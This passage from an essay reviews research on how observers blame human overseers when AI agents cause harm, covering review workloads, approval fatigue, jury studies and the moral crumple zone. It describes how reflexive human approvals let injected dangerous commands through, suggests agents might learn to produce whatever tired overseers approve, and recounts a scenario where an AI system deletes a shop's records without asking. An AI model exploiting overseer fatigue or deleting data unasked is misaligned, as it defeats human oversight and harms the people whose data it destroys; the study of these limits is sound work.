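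Their results supported the first two conditions but not the third. The second condition concerns the supervisor's power over the damaging act, which is more specific than general authority. A mother has that power if she is holding her toddler's hand when he throws a stone through a window, but not if he throws it at nursery, although she is his mother in both cases. This result is encouraging for overseers who could not step in. The lack of support for the third condition also suggests that participants weren't just looking for somebody who could afford to pay.

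But vicarious responsibility may mean only owing compensation. Participants in such an experiment also have a much easier task than people judging Robyn if they are told directly whether the supervisor could control the wrongdoer. People judging Robyn have to work out whether she could have stepped in from a description of what she was doing.

In a later experiment, reported in *Why the boss always gets the blame* (2018), Albert Newen, Pascale Willemsen and Kai Kaspar found that a person's social status affected how people distributed praise and blame more than his influence on what happened did. An employee got significantly more praise than his superior when his actions turned out well. So the extra blame for senior people that Hamilton reported may not come only from their greater power.

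People could blame the employee with the dozen agents more or less depending on how they see her status. Within the firm she may be quite junior, with a manager who decides how many agents she watches. An outsider who hears that she was "in charge of twelve agents" may think of her as the boss of a small department and blame her accordingly. The comparison with a boss is also misleading because a manager can often see that a member of staff is about to do something foolish and tell him to wait. Even if the employee had been looking at the right agent, she would have had nine seconds to notice the deletion, understand it and press the button.

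### Changing how much an overseer can do

The best evidence would come from experiments that vary only an overseer's real power to intervene. Researchers have recently come closer to this, although some measured how overseers judge themselves.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, put 274 participants in charge of a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten short flights. Something went wrong in every flight, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last flight, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they were.

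People with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and had known less about the situation. But people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, and the developer's share didn't change significantly with the number of options.

This closely resembles the result about manual modes. No participant could have saved the drone in the last flight, but those with several options felt more responsible than those with one. The simplest explanation is that they didn't know the other actions would have failed too. A participant who had chosen to land and watched the drone crash could easily think that she should have turned back. She would be overestimating her own capacity to prevent the crash, as observers seem to overestimate the car owner's. Participants gave their ratings after all ten flights, though,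 so earlier crashes may also have affected the ratings.

Faas and colleagues warn designers against "pseudo-choices", which give an overseer options without a real chance of preventing harm. Their participants felt responsible when they had a choice, but people who feel responsible may still be unable to do anything useful. Only the group given a single option, which the system had chosen, made better decisions.

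Observers' judgements do often follow how much control an overseer has. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites research in which people held humans less responsible as vehicles became more automated, partly because they thought the humans had less control. That research and the Robyn stories varied different things, so their results need not conflict. A higher level of automation changes what the vehicle lets anyone do, and observers can learn that from a one-line description. Robyn had the same controls in all five stories, and only her awareness changed.

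Something similar happens with weapons. In McManus, Mesick and Rutchick's *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, participants blamed human soldiers more than soldiers who had handed their duties to autonomous robots. They shifted blame to others when the humans were less involved in the harm or did not know about the programming that led to it. In the study of Robyn, her reduced ability did not lead participants to hold anyone else more responsible. The soldiers were ignorant of programming, whereas Robyn failed to notice something on the road, which was her whole job to watch. People probably excuse ignorance more readily when finding out was not part of the person's job.

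Even when overseers with less power receive less blame, it can be hard to tell which of their powers mattered. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* reports an experiment on legal decisions made with AI, in which the stories varied how much authority a human reviewer kept. Participants rated whether the reviewer could inspect the evidence, correct the AI, override its recommendations and influence the outcome. But the stories had already described these powers and varied them together, so the article warns that the ratings cannot show which of them affected responsibility. A reviewer who can override a decision but never sees the evidence is much less able to prevent a mistake than one who can do both, and stories that vary both powers together can't show whether observers notice this difference.

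### What a jury hears about an alert

In some medical cases, the overseer had time to act but may not have had a good reason to. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some read nothing about AI, while others read that the hospital used it, along with varying amounts of information about the AI.

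Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had detected the abnormality, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The abnormality was equally hard to see either way. But an alert seems to show that the radiologist could have found it, just as an alert on the employee's screen would seem to show that she could have stopped the deletion.

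Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes reduced this effect, and it was sensible of them to take the error rate into account. In a hypothetical case where 95 of every 100 scans the AI flags are normal, a radiologist who sees nothing on a flagged scan has good reason to think it is another false alarm. A juror who hears only about the one correct alert will think the radiologist ignored a clear warning. The same reasoning applies to any overseer whose alerts are usually wrong.

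In a follow-up published in March 2026, the researchers kept the missed abnormality the same and changed how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Jurors seem to have taken the second reading as a sign of care. If they had cared only about the radiologist's capacity to prevent the harm, the second reading might have counted against the radiologist, who had another chance to find the abnormality and still missed it.

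## One overseer and many agents

A radiologist who reads every scan twice can get through only about half as many in a day. The mock jurors were judging a single scan, so they had no reason to think about other patients waiting for results. Anyone supervising more AI agents than she can check has the same problem. The employee with a dozen agents could have reviewed any one agent's work but didn't have time to review all twelve, so each failure looks preventable by itself even though nobody in her position could have prevented them all.

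### How much one person can check

The number of agents one person supervises is her span of control. Suppose that she supervises N agents, that each takes r actions an hour that need review, and that each review takes t minutes. The agents then create N × r × t minutes of review work every hour, and she has 60 minutes to do it. The largest share of actions she can review is

share reviewed = 60 ÷ (N × r × t),

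or 100% if the result is more than 1.

If 50 agents each take six actions an hour and each review takes two minutes, reviewing an hour's actions would take 600 minutes, so the overseer can review at most 10% of them. If she spots 80% of the faults in the actions she reviews, she catches at most 8% of all faults. The table uses the same invented figures for r and t, and the same 80% detection rate.

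| Agents | Review work created each hour | Largest share reviewed | Share of all faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 minutes | 100% | 80% |
| 12 | 144 minutes | 42% | 33% |
| 50 | 600 minutes | 10% | 8% |
| 200 | 2,400 minutes | 2.5% | 2% |

Five agents would fill her hour exactly. With more than five, she can't catch up by working harder, because the formula is already based on her never taking a break.

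More careful reviews can catch fewer faults overall. If she reviews each action twice, she spends four minutes on each and gets through only 5% of them. Suppose the second review catches 80% of the faults that the first one missed. She then catches only 4.8% of all faults, down from 8%, although someone who looked only at her completed reviews would think she had improved, because she spots 96% of the faults in the actions she reviews.

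She can catch many more faults by choosing which actions to review. The 8% assumes that the actions she skips are no safer than the ones she checks. Suppose instead that 45 of the 300 actions each hour are deletions, payments or other risky steps, and that these contain 90% of the faults. If she spends all 30 of her reviews on them, she reviews 60% of the faults and catches 48%, which is six times as many as before but still less than half.

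The formula also leaves out how quickly harm happens. A review that starts ten minutes after a nine-second deletion may help the firm recover the records, but it can't prevent the loss. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that greater autonomy can shorten the time available to step in and increase the number of systems one person supervises.

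Nobody could watch everything the agents do in the largest runs. In September 2026, OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*. One person watching for all 88 hours would have had less than 32 seconds per agent. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figure of 2.7 million messages between the agents, or about 8.5 every second. Nobody had to read them all to trust the result, because a computer could check the finished proof, which took another 17 hours to prepare and verify. But checking an agent's work afterward can't undo a harm such as the deletion of a client's records.

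### Measured loads and approvals

Few companies publish the numbers needed for the formula. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 self-driving cars, or about 43 cars each. These workers answer requests from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously. If an answer took two minutes, one worker could keep up as long as each car sent no more than one request every 86 minutes. The actual rate is not public. When US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven self-driving car companies for theirs, all seven refused to give it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

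The Waymo workers also have a different duty from the employee's. Nobody expects them to notice a problem that a car hasn't sent a request for help with, so a large fleet doesn't by itself make their job impossible. An outsider who hears that someone is "responsible for 43 cars" may still imagine her monitoring all of them at once.

Software engineers seem to run fewer agents at once. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. He is one satisfied customer, so his account doesn't show what is typical. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers, in which 14% of those using AI said they had experienced "brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue. The workers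 most at risk used several AI tools or oversaw several agents. They were also early adopters and people known as high performers, so the agents may not explain all of their fatigue.

In the formula, actions that the overseer doesn't reach go ahead unreviewed, but many coding tools can instead stop and wait for approval. To keep 50 agents working this way, an overseer would have to approve 300 actions an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Officially, she would have reviewed everything, but the quality of each review would suffer, and there is now some evidence of how far it can fall.

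Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

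Anthropic published these results to argue for its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 80% assumed above. An overseer who reviewed 10% of the actions and caught 13.6% of the faults in them would catch about 1.4% of all faults.

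New users of Claude Code automatically approve every action instead of reviewing each one in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to get her own work done while also judging each of the agent's steps, and after many routine approvals she stops paying close attention. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes. She also does less of the underlying work herself, so she gradually loses the skill to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the problem could get worse if developers train agents on users' approvals, because the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

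One objection is that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. One reply is that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out. Anthropic's data gives the objection some support, though, because users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve. People evidently still push back when they have a whole plan to consider, but a long series of small approvals seems to wear them down.

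This matters for blame because an overseer's capacity to prevent a harm can fall during a single shift. An employee who would have recognised the deletion at 9 a.m. may approve it at 4 p.m. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that records each approval against a named person, so that "reflexive approval is attributable". The system would also restrict an agent or require a second approver when too many requests arrive at once. Without such limits, the record could badly mislead an observer. In the original story, the employee failed to notice the deletion. If her name appears beside an approval, she seems to have authorised it, and someone following the Path Model may ask what her reasons were when he should ask whether she had time to read the request.

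### The lifeguard and the two swimmers

The fourth experiment in Buckwalter and Turri's series is the closest to the employee's situation. Jessica is a lifeguard at a remote beach where two swimmers are about to drown. They are so far apart that she cannot physically rescue both. She rescues one, and the other drowns. Of the 41 participants, 93% chose the statement that she had a duty to rescue both swimmers but was unable to. In a separate question, 95% agreed that she was literally unable to rescue both. Average agreement that she deserved blame for the death was 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 7.

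Unlike Walter and the paralysed man at the pond, who could do nothing, Jessica could have saved the swimmer who drowned if she had gone to that one first. Participants still blamed her about as little as they blamed those men, so they don't seem to have reasoned that she was at fault because she could have saved that particular person.

A person may be able to do either of two things but not both. But if Jessica had a duty to save each swimmer, it is natural to conclude that she had a duty to save both, an inference philosophers call agglomeration. She could not save both, so anyone who accepts agglomeration and "ought implies can" must deny that she had a duty to save each swimmer. They could say instead that her duty was to save as many as she could, and that she fully met it.

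Participants couldn't give that answer because all four statements concerned a duty to rescue both swimmers. Someone who thought Jessica had done everything her duty required had to say either that she had a duty to save both or that she had none. The 93% therefore doesn't settle how people understand a duty that covers more cases than anyone can handle. That matters for the employee, who fails every day if her duty is to catch every dangerous action but may never have failed if it is to make the best use of her hour.

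The low blame rating is easier to interpret, but it is still above the minimum. Two of the 41 participants didn't accept that Jessica was unable to save both swimmers. Even if both gave her the maximum rating of 7, the other 39 must have averaged about 1.6, so some people who accepted her inability rated her blame above 1. Many of them may still have disagreed that she deserved blame.

A more serious limitation is that every participant read the same story, in which Jessica, a lifeguard, saves one of two swimmers. Participants blamed her very little, but Buckwalter and Turri did not compare her with a lifeguard who had one swimmer to save, or ten, so the experiment can't show whether blame depends on the number of people in danger.

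### Why the limit is harder to see at a desk

If blame depended only on capacity, people should blame the employee no more than Jessica. Jessica knew that both swimmers were drowning and had to leave one of them, whereas the employee didn't know that the deletion was happening. Under the Path Model, that ignorance is a further reason to excuse the employee.

But the employee's limit is harder to see than the one in the swimmers' story. Anyone can picture two swimmers far apart in the sea, and the story said that saving both was impossible. To see the employee's limit, an outsider needs to know how many agents she had, how often they acted and how long a proper review took, and then multiply these to get the total review time. Twelve agents may not sound like many to someone who has never supervised any. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating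 a takeover button as proof of effective control.

Participants also read that Jessica rushed in and saved somebody. But when the employee stops a bad deletion, the client's records stay where they were and the client may never hear about it, so the employee's failures come to light much more reliably than her successes.

Hindsight makes the limit on an overseer's time even harder to see. Suppose an overseer works an eight-hour day and has 50 agents, which together take 2,400 actions that need review. If each review takes two minutes, she can review at most 240 of them. If one action in a thousand is harmful, she should expect to miss about two harmful actions every day. After each one, an investigator could truthfully say that a two-minute review would probably have caught it. This kind of argument is persuasive in court. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in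 radiology*, observed that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to convince them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it.

The investigator's statement is true, but the ability it describes was of little use to the overseer. A burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination can dial every number in it, yet we wouldn't normally say he could have opened the safe. The overseer was in the same position with her 2,400 actions.

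But she did choose which actions to check, and people could fairly criticise her if she knew which were risky and ignored the difference. In the example with 45 risky actions, concentrating on those let her catch six times as many faults. People could also ask what she did before the work started, since an hour spent improving the agents' instructions might prevent more harm than an hour of review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers oversee agents by setting limits and instructions in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the results afterwards.

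Even a sensible method of choosing which actions to check will miss some harmful ones, and an observer may still fault the overseer for skipping them. Software that ranks actions by risk might help her choose, but it could also be used against her. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers who studied the mock jurors, warns that radiologists who disagree with AI and turn out to be wrong will have the disagreement held against them. An overseer who departs from the software's ranking, even for a good reason, takes the same risk.

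Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers* describes two American malpractice cases in which lawyers used radiologists' heavy workloads as grounds for blaming them. In one, a radiologist missed a bleed in the brain of a patient who died the next day. The family's side obtained his computer records, which showed that he had spent an average of half a second on each of almost 700 images, and their lawyer called him lax. He settled for $2 million. In the other case, a lawyer accused a radiologist of reading too many X-rays to make more money, and the radiologist settled for $1 million. Sagar Kulkarni and colleagues, who analysed both cases, object that jurors have no standard for judging how long a scan should take. Radiologists routinely spend less than a second on each image of a large scan, even though half a second sounds reckless.

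Neither case reached a verdict, and the radiologist who missed the bleed accepted that his error was indefensible, so the settlements are poor evidence of what the public thinks. They do show that an overloaded overseer can face criticism whichever way she works. If she has an hour to review 300 actions, critics can call her careless for spending 12 seconds on each, or ask why she never opened 270 of them if she spends two minutes on each of the other 30.

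### Whether blame would fall as the number of agents rises

No published experiment appears to have varied how many agents a person oversees and measured how much others blame her. The nearest evidence about workers with little influence comes from *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019). In its scenario, a control room's alert system was so much more accurate than the human operator that he did best by always following it. The researchers calculated that he contributed nothing himself and so had no causal responsibility for the result. Outside observers, such as managers, consistently assigned operators much more responsibility than that.

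This suggests that people may not reduce an overseer's responsibility in proportion to her influence. But "responsibility" is as ambiguous here as it was in the study of Robyn. An overseer of 50 agents also has some influence, because she can choose which actions to review.

Suppose researchers gave people the same story about a missed deletion and changed only the number of agents, from 4 to 12, 50 or 10,000. The effect on blame would depend on how people reason.

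| How observers reason | Predicted blame as the number of agents rises |
|---|---|
| They estimate how much of the work she could have reviewed | Falls steadily once she can no longer review everything |
| They ask whether she could have checked the agent that failed | Stays about the same |
| They excuse her only when the task is obviously absurd | Stays about the same up to 50, then drops sharply at 10,000 |
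| They take a large number as a sign of high rank, or of recklessness in accepting it | Rises |

The Path Model predicts the steady fall in blame if observers understand the workload. If they don't, they could follow the model's steps honestly and still blame the overseer as much for missing one agent in 50 as for missing one in four. The sharp drop fits Alicke's view that people mostly distort facts that are open to interpretation, since nobody could seriously claim that one person can watch 10,000 agents. Blame could also rise, because observers may take her for a boss. If she had asked for more agents, she might also seem greedy, like the radiologist whose accuser said he read too many X-rays.

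The sharp drop seems the most likely result among people who don't know how long a review takes. A manager might plausibly supervise 12 or 50 people, so neither number of agents would make the task look impossible. This is a guess, but a study could easily test it by telling half the participants how many minutes of review work the agents created each hour. If blame then falls steadily, ignorance of the workload was the problem. If blame hardly changes, people are either judging the single missed action or blaming the overseer for something other than how much she could review.

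Missing one deletion looks like a poor record with four agents but a good one with 50, so in such an experiment an overseer with more agents could receive less blame just because she seems more competent. The researchers could prevent this by telling everyone what proportion of harmful actions she had caught. They should also keep constant who decided how many agents she would have, because people may judge her differently if she chose the number herself than if her manager imposed it.

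Participants should then say separately whether the overseer could have caught this failure and whether she could have caught every failure like it. Someone who answers yes to the first question and no to the second has understood her situation. If people who give those answers still blame her heavily, explaining that she had too many agents to check everything will not protect her from blame.

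## How blame is divided among overseer, AI system and organisation

People who accept that nobody could have checked all twelve agents may stop blaming the employee for the deletion. They might instead blame the agent that deleted the records, the company that developed it, or the firm that gave one person twelve agents to watch. Or they might blame no one and see the loss as bad luck.

Under the Path Model, the firm is a strong candidate for blame. It helped cause the loss by setting the workload, it had a duty to protect its client's records, and it had months to hire a second overseer, while the employee had nine seconds to press stop. An outsider who doesn't know about the workload can't see this, and may also confuse the firm with the AI system's developer. Most of the experiments below asked about the company behind the AI system, so people could blame that company heavily without considering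 who decided how many agents one person would supervise.

### Ratings and shares

Researchers measure how people divide blame by asking participants either to rate each party separately, for example from 0 to 100, or to divide 100% among them. With separate ratings, a participant can blame everyone heavily or nobody at all. With shares, someone who divides blame equally between two parties has to give them 50% each, whether they blame them slightly or heavily.

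A party's share of the blame can also change even if nobody's opinion of that party does. Suppose an observer first rates the employee and the firm at 40 each.

| What the observer then learns | Rating of the employee | Rating of the firm | Employee's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| The firm refused to hire a second overseer | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| The logs partly clear the employee | 20 | 40 | 33% |

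He blames the employee as much as before in the second row and half as much in the third, but her share is the same in both. A researcher who had only the shares couldn't tell whether he had excused her. Courts often need shares because they have to divide the damages, but separate ratings are more useful for finding out whether an overseer gets undeserved blame.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a whole automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear most of the moral and legal responsibility, even if she had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

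One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on the reading from another tank and inferred that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. When the accident began, workers were trying to fix a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". When an official report came out, an Associated Press article opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the poor design of the control room only at the end.

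The operators did make the accident worse, so they weren't helpless in the way the employee was. Elish objects that the public account left out the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do. She chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often only the operator is blamed.

The idea also combines the claim that an overseer gets more blame than her control justifies with the claim that her presence protects the organisation. Testing the second claim requires comparing similar failures with and without an overseer. Two findings from research on cars fit that claim. People blamed a machine driver less when a human monitor had also failed, and they held manufacturers somewhat less liable when a car had a manual mode.

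A firm can also defend itself by pointing to its overseers. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth Group, alleging that an algorithm had denied the patients necessary care. As Killoran and Park (2026) report in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, the company denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. This is a good defence if the reviewers had the time and authority to overrule the tool. Otherwise, it directs attention to people who had little control.

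*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) is the most direct test of the crumple zone. People eligible for jury service judged two cases in which a machine handed a decision over to a human and harm followed: a crash involving a semi-autonomous car, and a bail decision that relied on a racially biased algorithm. Participants put more fault on the human than on the machine, its developers or the company responsible for it, whether Avery asked about fault, blame, cause or legal liability. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally between them.

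This strongly supports Elish, because participants could have faulted the company and mostly didn't. Avery also argues that the human was in such a bad position that she probably couldn't have met any relevant standard of care. Participants may not have realised this, since teaching people about handoffs in a final study seemed to correct part of the bias. Some of them had probably overestimated how well a person can take over at the last second. Participants' views of machines are another likely reason they blamed the human, as Avery found that they assigned more fault to the parties they considered more capable of moral judgement.

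### An AI as a teammate

Much of this may depend on whether people think a machine can be responsible for anything. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies with 1,801 people about a two-member team that approves loans at a bank. One member is human, and the other is either a second human or an AI system. An audit finds that the team made a mistake, but nothing in the story shows which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on sliders from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for the first member.

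| The team's mistake | First member | Responsibility when paired with an AI | Responsibility when paired with a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating between applicants | "You" | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| Falsifying clients' finances | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| Assigning wrong file numbers | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| Lending more than clients could repay | "You" | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
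| Discriminating between applicants, repeated | "Jo" | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| Discriminating between applicants, repeated | "You" | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

People assigned more responsibility to the human than to the AI in every version, even when they imagined themselves in the human's role. The article's summary table lists the largest difference as 14 points, but the averages in its text give 13. People also thought the human had more autonomy than the AI. In the second study, adjusting for perceived autonomy reduced the average difference in responsibility from 12.2 points to 6.8, although this kind of analysis can't show whether people judged autonomy or responsibility first.

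The slider makes these results hard to apply to blame. Suppose a participant thinks that each human on the team deserves mild blame, 30 out of 100, and that a machine can't deserve any. She would set the slider to 50 for two colleagues and to 100 for a human and an AI, although she blames the first human equally in both cases. Nyilasy and colleagues therefore show that people give an AI a smaller part of a team's responsibility, but not that people blame a human more when the teammate is an AI.

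Participants also disagreed more about the mixed teams. When the team had falsified clients' finances, the standard deviation was 23 points for a human with an AI and 11 for two humans. Some people probably gave the human nearly all the responsibility, while others gave most of it to the AI.

The slider did not include the bank, which had set up the team and chosen its methods, so participants who thought the managers were mainly at fault could not say so. The studies therefore do not show whether employers escape blame when they pair staff with an AI.

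### Where the AI's share goes

In court, jurors can't assign any fault to an AI. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the blame jurors would have given it. They recruited 199 people in the United States, all with university degrees, to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which somebody had lost $100,000, and divided the fault among the victim, the person who used an AI system, the company that developed and deployed it, and the AI itself.

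In one case a little like the employee's, the owners of an electronics shop and a restaurant share a web server. The restaurant owner gives an AI system the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning his neighbour's data. The AI system finds that the server is full and, without asking, deletes old records, most of which belong to the shop. The shop's owner managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

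Before dividing the fault, jurors answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, meant to cause it, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues used the answers to test the Path Model. Among parties who had caused the harm unintentionally, they ranked those who both should and could have prevented it highest, then those who met only one of these conditions, then those who met neither.

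In 84.0% of 381 pairs with different ranks, the higher-ranked party received at least as much fault as the other. Ties counted as successes, so guessing would do better than 50%. When the researchers shuffled each juror's shares at random among the parties, the figure was 57.6%. The jurors therefore covered 62% of the distance between chance and a perfect score:

(84.0 − 57.6) ÷ (100 − 57.6) = 0.62.

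The model was much worse at predicting how much blame each party received. Under the model, two parties with the same answers to all the questions should receive similar shares. Their shares were within 10 points of each other in only 37.3% of 287 pairs, compared with 26.9% after shuffling. By the same calculation, this is only 14% of the way from the shuffled result to 100%.

This is good evidence that the model gets the order of blame right in cases with several parties, but much weaker evidence about inability. In the researchers' four cases, every party whose capacity they asked about could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort, so most of the differences in rank came from obligation. Nobody had a duty they could not carry out, as the employee did. The ranking would also place her equal with the accountant who sees the alert on her screen, since she has only the obligation and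 he has only the capacity.

About 36% of jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI. Three jurors who had first divided the fault the same way in a case about a leaked novel then divided it differently from one another.

| | Victim | User | Company | AI |
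|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% |
| Juror A without the AI | 10% | 35% | 55% | |
| Juror B without the AI | 12% | 41% | 47% | |
| Juror C without the AI | 25% | 45% | 30% | |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B divided each remaining share by 0.85, which kept the three parties' shares in the same proportions. Juror C gave more blame to the victim and the user and less to the company.

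If the company ought to take all of its AI's fault, then B and C both assigned some of it to the wrong people. By that standard, the victim or the user received part of the AI's share in 71 of the 97 divisions that had included AI fault (73%). But B may have given the user a larger share only because the shares had to add up to 100%, without thinking any worse of the user. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this rescaling, the victim or the user still received extra fault in 26 of 95 divisions (27%).

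The lower figure better indicates whether jurors changed their view of the people involved. But it doesn't show that the average juror moved blame away from the company, because some jurors, like A, gave the company more than a proportional share. People may also change their numbers simply because they are repeating a task, and no group repeated it with the AI still on the list.

The users were a fan who had cloned an influencer's voice, a man who passed on diet advice to a friend, an editor who uploaded a manuscript, and the restaurant owner. None was an appointed overseer. The employee has a duty to watch her agents, so jurors might move even more of an AI's share to her. But her firm is also a user of the AI, and the study does not show how jurors would divide a user's share between an employee and the employer who set her workload.

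American juries sometimes have to divide fault between an employee and an employer. Nguyen and colleagues mention *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court held the employer responsible for both shares, 64% in total, because employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work. A firm may therefore save no money by shifting fault to its overseer, but it may still protect its reputation.

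In the last part of the experiment, jurors divided the fault again after learning how their shares would turn into payments. Some learned of rules with thresholds, where a small change in one share could greatly change what the victim received. These jurors moved a share across a threshold in only 10 of 258 divisions, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had learned of rules without thresholds. Those who moved a share across a threshold and gave a reason didn't mention the money.

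One juror initially assigned no fault to the company whose AI suggested a diet. After learning that the victim could recover full damages from any defendant at least 1% at fault, he raised the company's share to 10%. He explained that the company could perhaps have trained the AI to ask about medical conditions. This resembles the blame validation in Alicke's model, but a handful of jurors is too few to show how common it is.

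### Developers and founders

Separate ratings show more clearly how much people blame an organisation. Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* includes a version of the bank-hacking story that adds a developer. The developer has not done adequate security tests and expects users to watch the AI continuously, but the user asks it to make money and then goes grocery shopping. The 78 participants blamed the developer most and the user least, even though only the user was in a position to watch the AI.

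In an earlier experiment, other participants read a similar story without the developer or the shopping trip. The table compares the average blame ratings and also shows them as shares.

| | Rating without developer | Rating with developer | Share without developer | Share with developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 50 | 36 | 40% | 19% |
| AI | 74 | 68 | 60% | 37% |
| Developer | | 82 | | 44% |

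The AI's share of the blame fell by more than a third, but its blame rating fell only slightly, and that fall could easily be due to chance. Although the user now had an obvious fault of his own, his blame rating fell by 13 points, which was just enough to be statistically significant.

People may blame each party less simply because they have more parties to consider, even if none of them is a more suitable culprit. Carro and Lagnado found an even larger fall in blame for the user in another experiment, in which they described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, although nobody in the two-component version had done anything worse. Meier and colleagues found a related pattern in their third experiment, where blame for one party reduced blame for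 the other, whether it was a human or a machine.

This effect seems to have limits. When the user told the AI outright to hack the bank, average blame for him was about 87 whether or not the story included a careless developer. A second culprit reduces blame for someone whose own part was small or innocent, and people would probably see the employee's part that way if they knew her circumstances.

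In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025) compared a human therapist with an AI therapist. Their 298 participants read about a patient who harms herself a few hours after a session. The therapist is either an AI designed by a company's founder or a man trained by the founder of the helpline he works for. A clinician had recommended the service. The therapist is warm, follows a script, or is uncaring. Participants rated how much each party was to blame.

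Participants blamed the human and AI therapists about equally. When the human therapist was uncaring, they blamed him far more than the founder who had trained him, but when the AI was uncaring, they did not blame it significantly more or less than its designer. One participant excused the founder of the AI company because he "wasn't directly involved in the care of the lady", but participants made comments of this kind more often about the helpline.

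This suggests that a human worker can shield an organisation from blame in a way that an AI does not, but the uncaring therapist had done something wrong himself. When he was warm or followed a script, participants didn't blame him significantly more than the founder. The scripted therapist is the closest of the three to the employee, because someone following a script has little freedom to do better. Each group had only about fifty people, though, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

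### Overseers, workers and users

Elish's idea fits some of these results better than others. The table lists who received more blame, responsibility or fault when participants judged both a human and an organisation.

| Study | The human's part | The organisation | Who received more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | Took over from a machine | The machine's developers and company | The human |
| Beckers and colleagues | Was supposed to watch a partly automated car | The car's manufacturer | The human |
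| Qiao and colleagues | Was uncaring towards a patient | The founder of the helpline | The human |
| Carro and Lagnado | Used an AI and left it alone | A developer that had neglected its tests | The developer |
| Arnestad and colleagues | Owned a fully autonomous car | The car's manufacturer | The manufacturer |

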